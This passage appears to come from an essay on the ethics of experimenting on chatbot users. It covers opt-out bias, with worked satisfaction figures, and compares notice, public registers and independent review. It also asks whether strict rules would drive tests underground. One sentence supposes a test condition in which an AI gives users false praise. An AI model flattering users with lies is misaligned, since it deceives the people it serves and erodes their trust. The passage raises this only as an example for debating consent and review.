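The user who discovered the test of shorter plans in Claude Code wanted notice and a way to opt out. An opt-out respects people who don't want to take part, but it can make the result misleading if they would have reacted differently from everyone else.

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied with its warm tone, and the company is considering a brisk one. One user in ten is attached to the warm tone, and only 20% of these users would be satisfied with the brisk tone. Among the others, satisfaction would rise from 80% to 84%. If the company gave everyone the brisk tone, overall satisfaction would fall to 77.6%. The table shows the results of a test in which all the attached users opted out.

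| Design of the test | Satisfied with warm tone | Satisfied with brisk tone | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | 80% | 77.6% | −2.4 points |
| Users opt out before assignment | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Users leave the brisk arm, and the company drops them | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Users leave the brisk arm, and the company still counts them there | 80% | 83.6% | +3.6 points |

When people opt out before assignment, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but it applies only to those who stayed. The company would conclude that the brisk tone is better and then impose it on the people who had avoided it. In the last row, the users attached to the warm tone have gone back to it and are as satisfied as before. Counting them in the brisk arm correctly shows what happens if the company introduces the brisk tone and lets people switch back. If the company plans to remove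 the warm tone at launch, this result is also misleading.

The size of the problem depends on how many people opt out. The company knows that 80% of those who opted out like the warm tone, but not how many would like the brisk one. If 10% of users opt out, the true effect across all users could be between a fall of 4.4 points and a rise of 5.6. If only 1% do, it must be a rise of between 3.2 and 4.2 points, so the opt-out adds little uncertainty. Companies can therefore offer an opt-out more often than they might think. They should report how many people used it and ask some of them why.

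### Notice, registers and review compared

Each way of making tests more acceptable answers a different objection.

| Option | Objection it answers | Cost to validity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | Users don't know that the company runs tests | Very small | Almost none |
| Opt-out | Users can't refuse | Small if few people leave | Little once it exists |
| Opt-in panel | Users have not agreed | Often large, because volunteers differ from other users | Weeks or more to recruit |
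| Disclosure afterwards | The company never admits what it did | None for that test, some for later ones | None before the test |
| Public register | Tests and their results stay hidden | Small if details appear after the test | Little |
| Independent review | The company judges its own risks | Usually none | Days to months |

A standing notice is easy to post, but few people may see it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of Facebook users in which about 74% did not know that the site collected information on their interests for advertising until the survey sent them to the page that showed it. A notice in the chatbot's settings would probably do no better. It would help more if it appeared when people sign up and again when they complain about a change. It should also list the kinds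 of policy the company never tests without asking.

Disclosure after a test is most important when the test deceived people, since they may still believe what the company told them. OkCupid corrected its false match scores for this reason. Disclosure also has to reach the people who were tested. Researchers who ran a voting experiment on Facebook in 2010 told a review board that participants would learn more from journal articles, Facebook's blog and the press. The press reported the results widely, but readers could not tell from the coverage whether they had been in the study. A message to each user would solve this, but it could upset people needlessly after a harmless test and make them suspicious during the next one.

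A register would let outsiders see which tests a company had run and whether it had reported only the favorable results. It would be more practical to list only tests of safety features, emotional effects, prices and vulnerable groups, because a register of every minor design test would be useless. The company could record the versions being compared and the main measure with an outside body before the test, then publish them when it ends. This would prevent the company from choosing a new measure after seeing the results, and users wouldn't be told what to look for during the test. Competitors would learn something, but less than if the company had to publish its plans in advance.

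Independent review is the only one of these options that can stop a dangerous test before it starts, but it has to be selective. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of Microsoft's 100,000 yearly tests, they would need nearly 17,000 hours a year, the work of about nine people. Ten minutes would also be far too short for a test on suicidal users, though far more than a button test needs. A company could approve harmless tests automatically under written rules and send only the risky ones to reviewers outside the product team or the company.

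Reviewers can't consent on users' behalf. A review board might decide that a test in which an AI gives users false praise is nearly harmless, but a user could still reasonably resent the lie. Letting users opt out doesn't make a dangerous test condition safe. For a risky test, the company may need both review and consent.

### Would stricter rules drive tests underground?

The title of Meyer's 2014 *Nature* comment, *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*, sums up a common argument against strict rules. If companies face outrage and legal trouble for publishing an experiment but not for changing the product without a test, they will keep their experiments secret or stop running them. Users would still get new policies, but the public would know less about their effects.

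The earlier example of a new safeguard shows how strict rules could increase harm even at a company that wants only to reduce it. The company was 70% confident in the new version, and testing it for a month would prevent 275 more harms over a year than adopting it untested. Suppose the company must first wait for a review that finds nothing wrong, while the current safeguard allows 1,000 harms a month.

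| What the company does | Expected harms over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Tests immediately | 10,405 |
| Tests after one month of review | 10,545 |
| Tests after two months of review | 10,685 |
| Adopts the new version untested, with no review | 10,680 |
| Adopts the new version untested after two months of review | 10,900 |

If tests need review but launches don't, a two-month wait for review cancels the whole benefit of testing, and the company might as well launch the new version without testing it. Testing is better again if launches need review too. A rule that applies only to tests can therefore make users less safe, even if the reviewers are sensible and nobody is trying to avoid them.

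This is a good argument against requiring slow review only for tests, but not against review in general. In this example, a two-month review would have to prevent about 280 harms to make up for the delay, which it could do by catching a serious fault in the new version. The review could also take a week instead of two months. And a regulator could require the same review for any policy that might seriously hurt people, whether the company plans to test it or give it to everyone. That would be harder to enforce because companies change their products constantly and would dispute which changes are risky, although they would also dispute which tests are risky.

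Most companies would also probably keep testing despite some added paperwork, because the results are valuable to them. Most tests are already undisclosed. Anthropic's customers learned about the shorter plans because one of them examined the program's code. A rule requiring companies to register such tests could reveal more of them than it led companies to hide.

Publication of test results is more at risk, since other companies will have noticed how publishing hurt Facebook. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by basing a company's duties on what a test might do to people, so that publishing the results adds none. They could also protect employees who report dangerous tests their company has hidden, since employees are more likely than users to know about them.
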